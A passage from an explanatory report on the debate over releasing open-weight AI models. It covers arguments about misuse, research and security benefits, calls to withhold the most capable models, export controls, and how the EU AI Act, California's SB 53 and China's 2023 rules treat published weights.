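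The letter argues that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because people can misuse or break into those too. The thefts of API keys from Anthropic's customers support that point. The text on Microsoft's website also calls for targeted rules against unlawful copying of closed models, not sweeping restrictions on useful techniques. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the dispute to early scepticism about open-source software, which later became a foundation of the internet. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells chips to people who run open models.

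The benefits of open models don't depend on those companies' motives. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have retired it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated toxic conversations on social media, which most hosted models' filters would have blocked. Open weights also let more people decide what a model should refuse, and can increase competition among businesses that build on models. However, they do little to reduce dependence on the few companies that supply the chips, and some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

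Advocates also expect open models to help defenders. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Many attackers would get the tools anyway. The argument may be weaker for models, because a capable model can supply some of the expertise that a traditional tool requires of its user.

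Other people support open weights in general but want limits on the most capable models. OpenAI signed the letter, yet its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with near state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These positions are compatible if a developer publishes most models but withholds those with dangerous abilities. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also look for an option between fully open and fully closed release.

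Limits on open model releases would have to cover several countries to work. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If only the United States banned such releases, attackers could still download the stronger Chinese model, while American users who need a domestic open model would lose access to one. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

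### How current laws treat open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce that risk whether the model is open or hosted. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services to the public in mainland China to stop illegal output and act against users who break the law. A company that hosts an open model for the Chinese public has these duties, but a laboratory that only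 publishes the weights generally does not.
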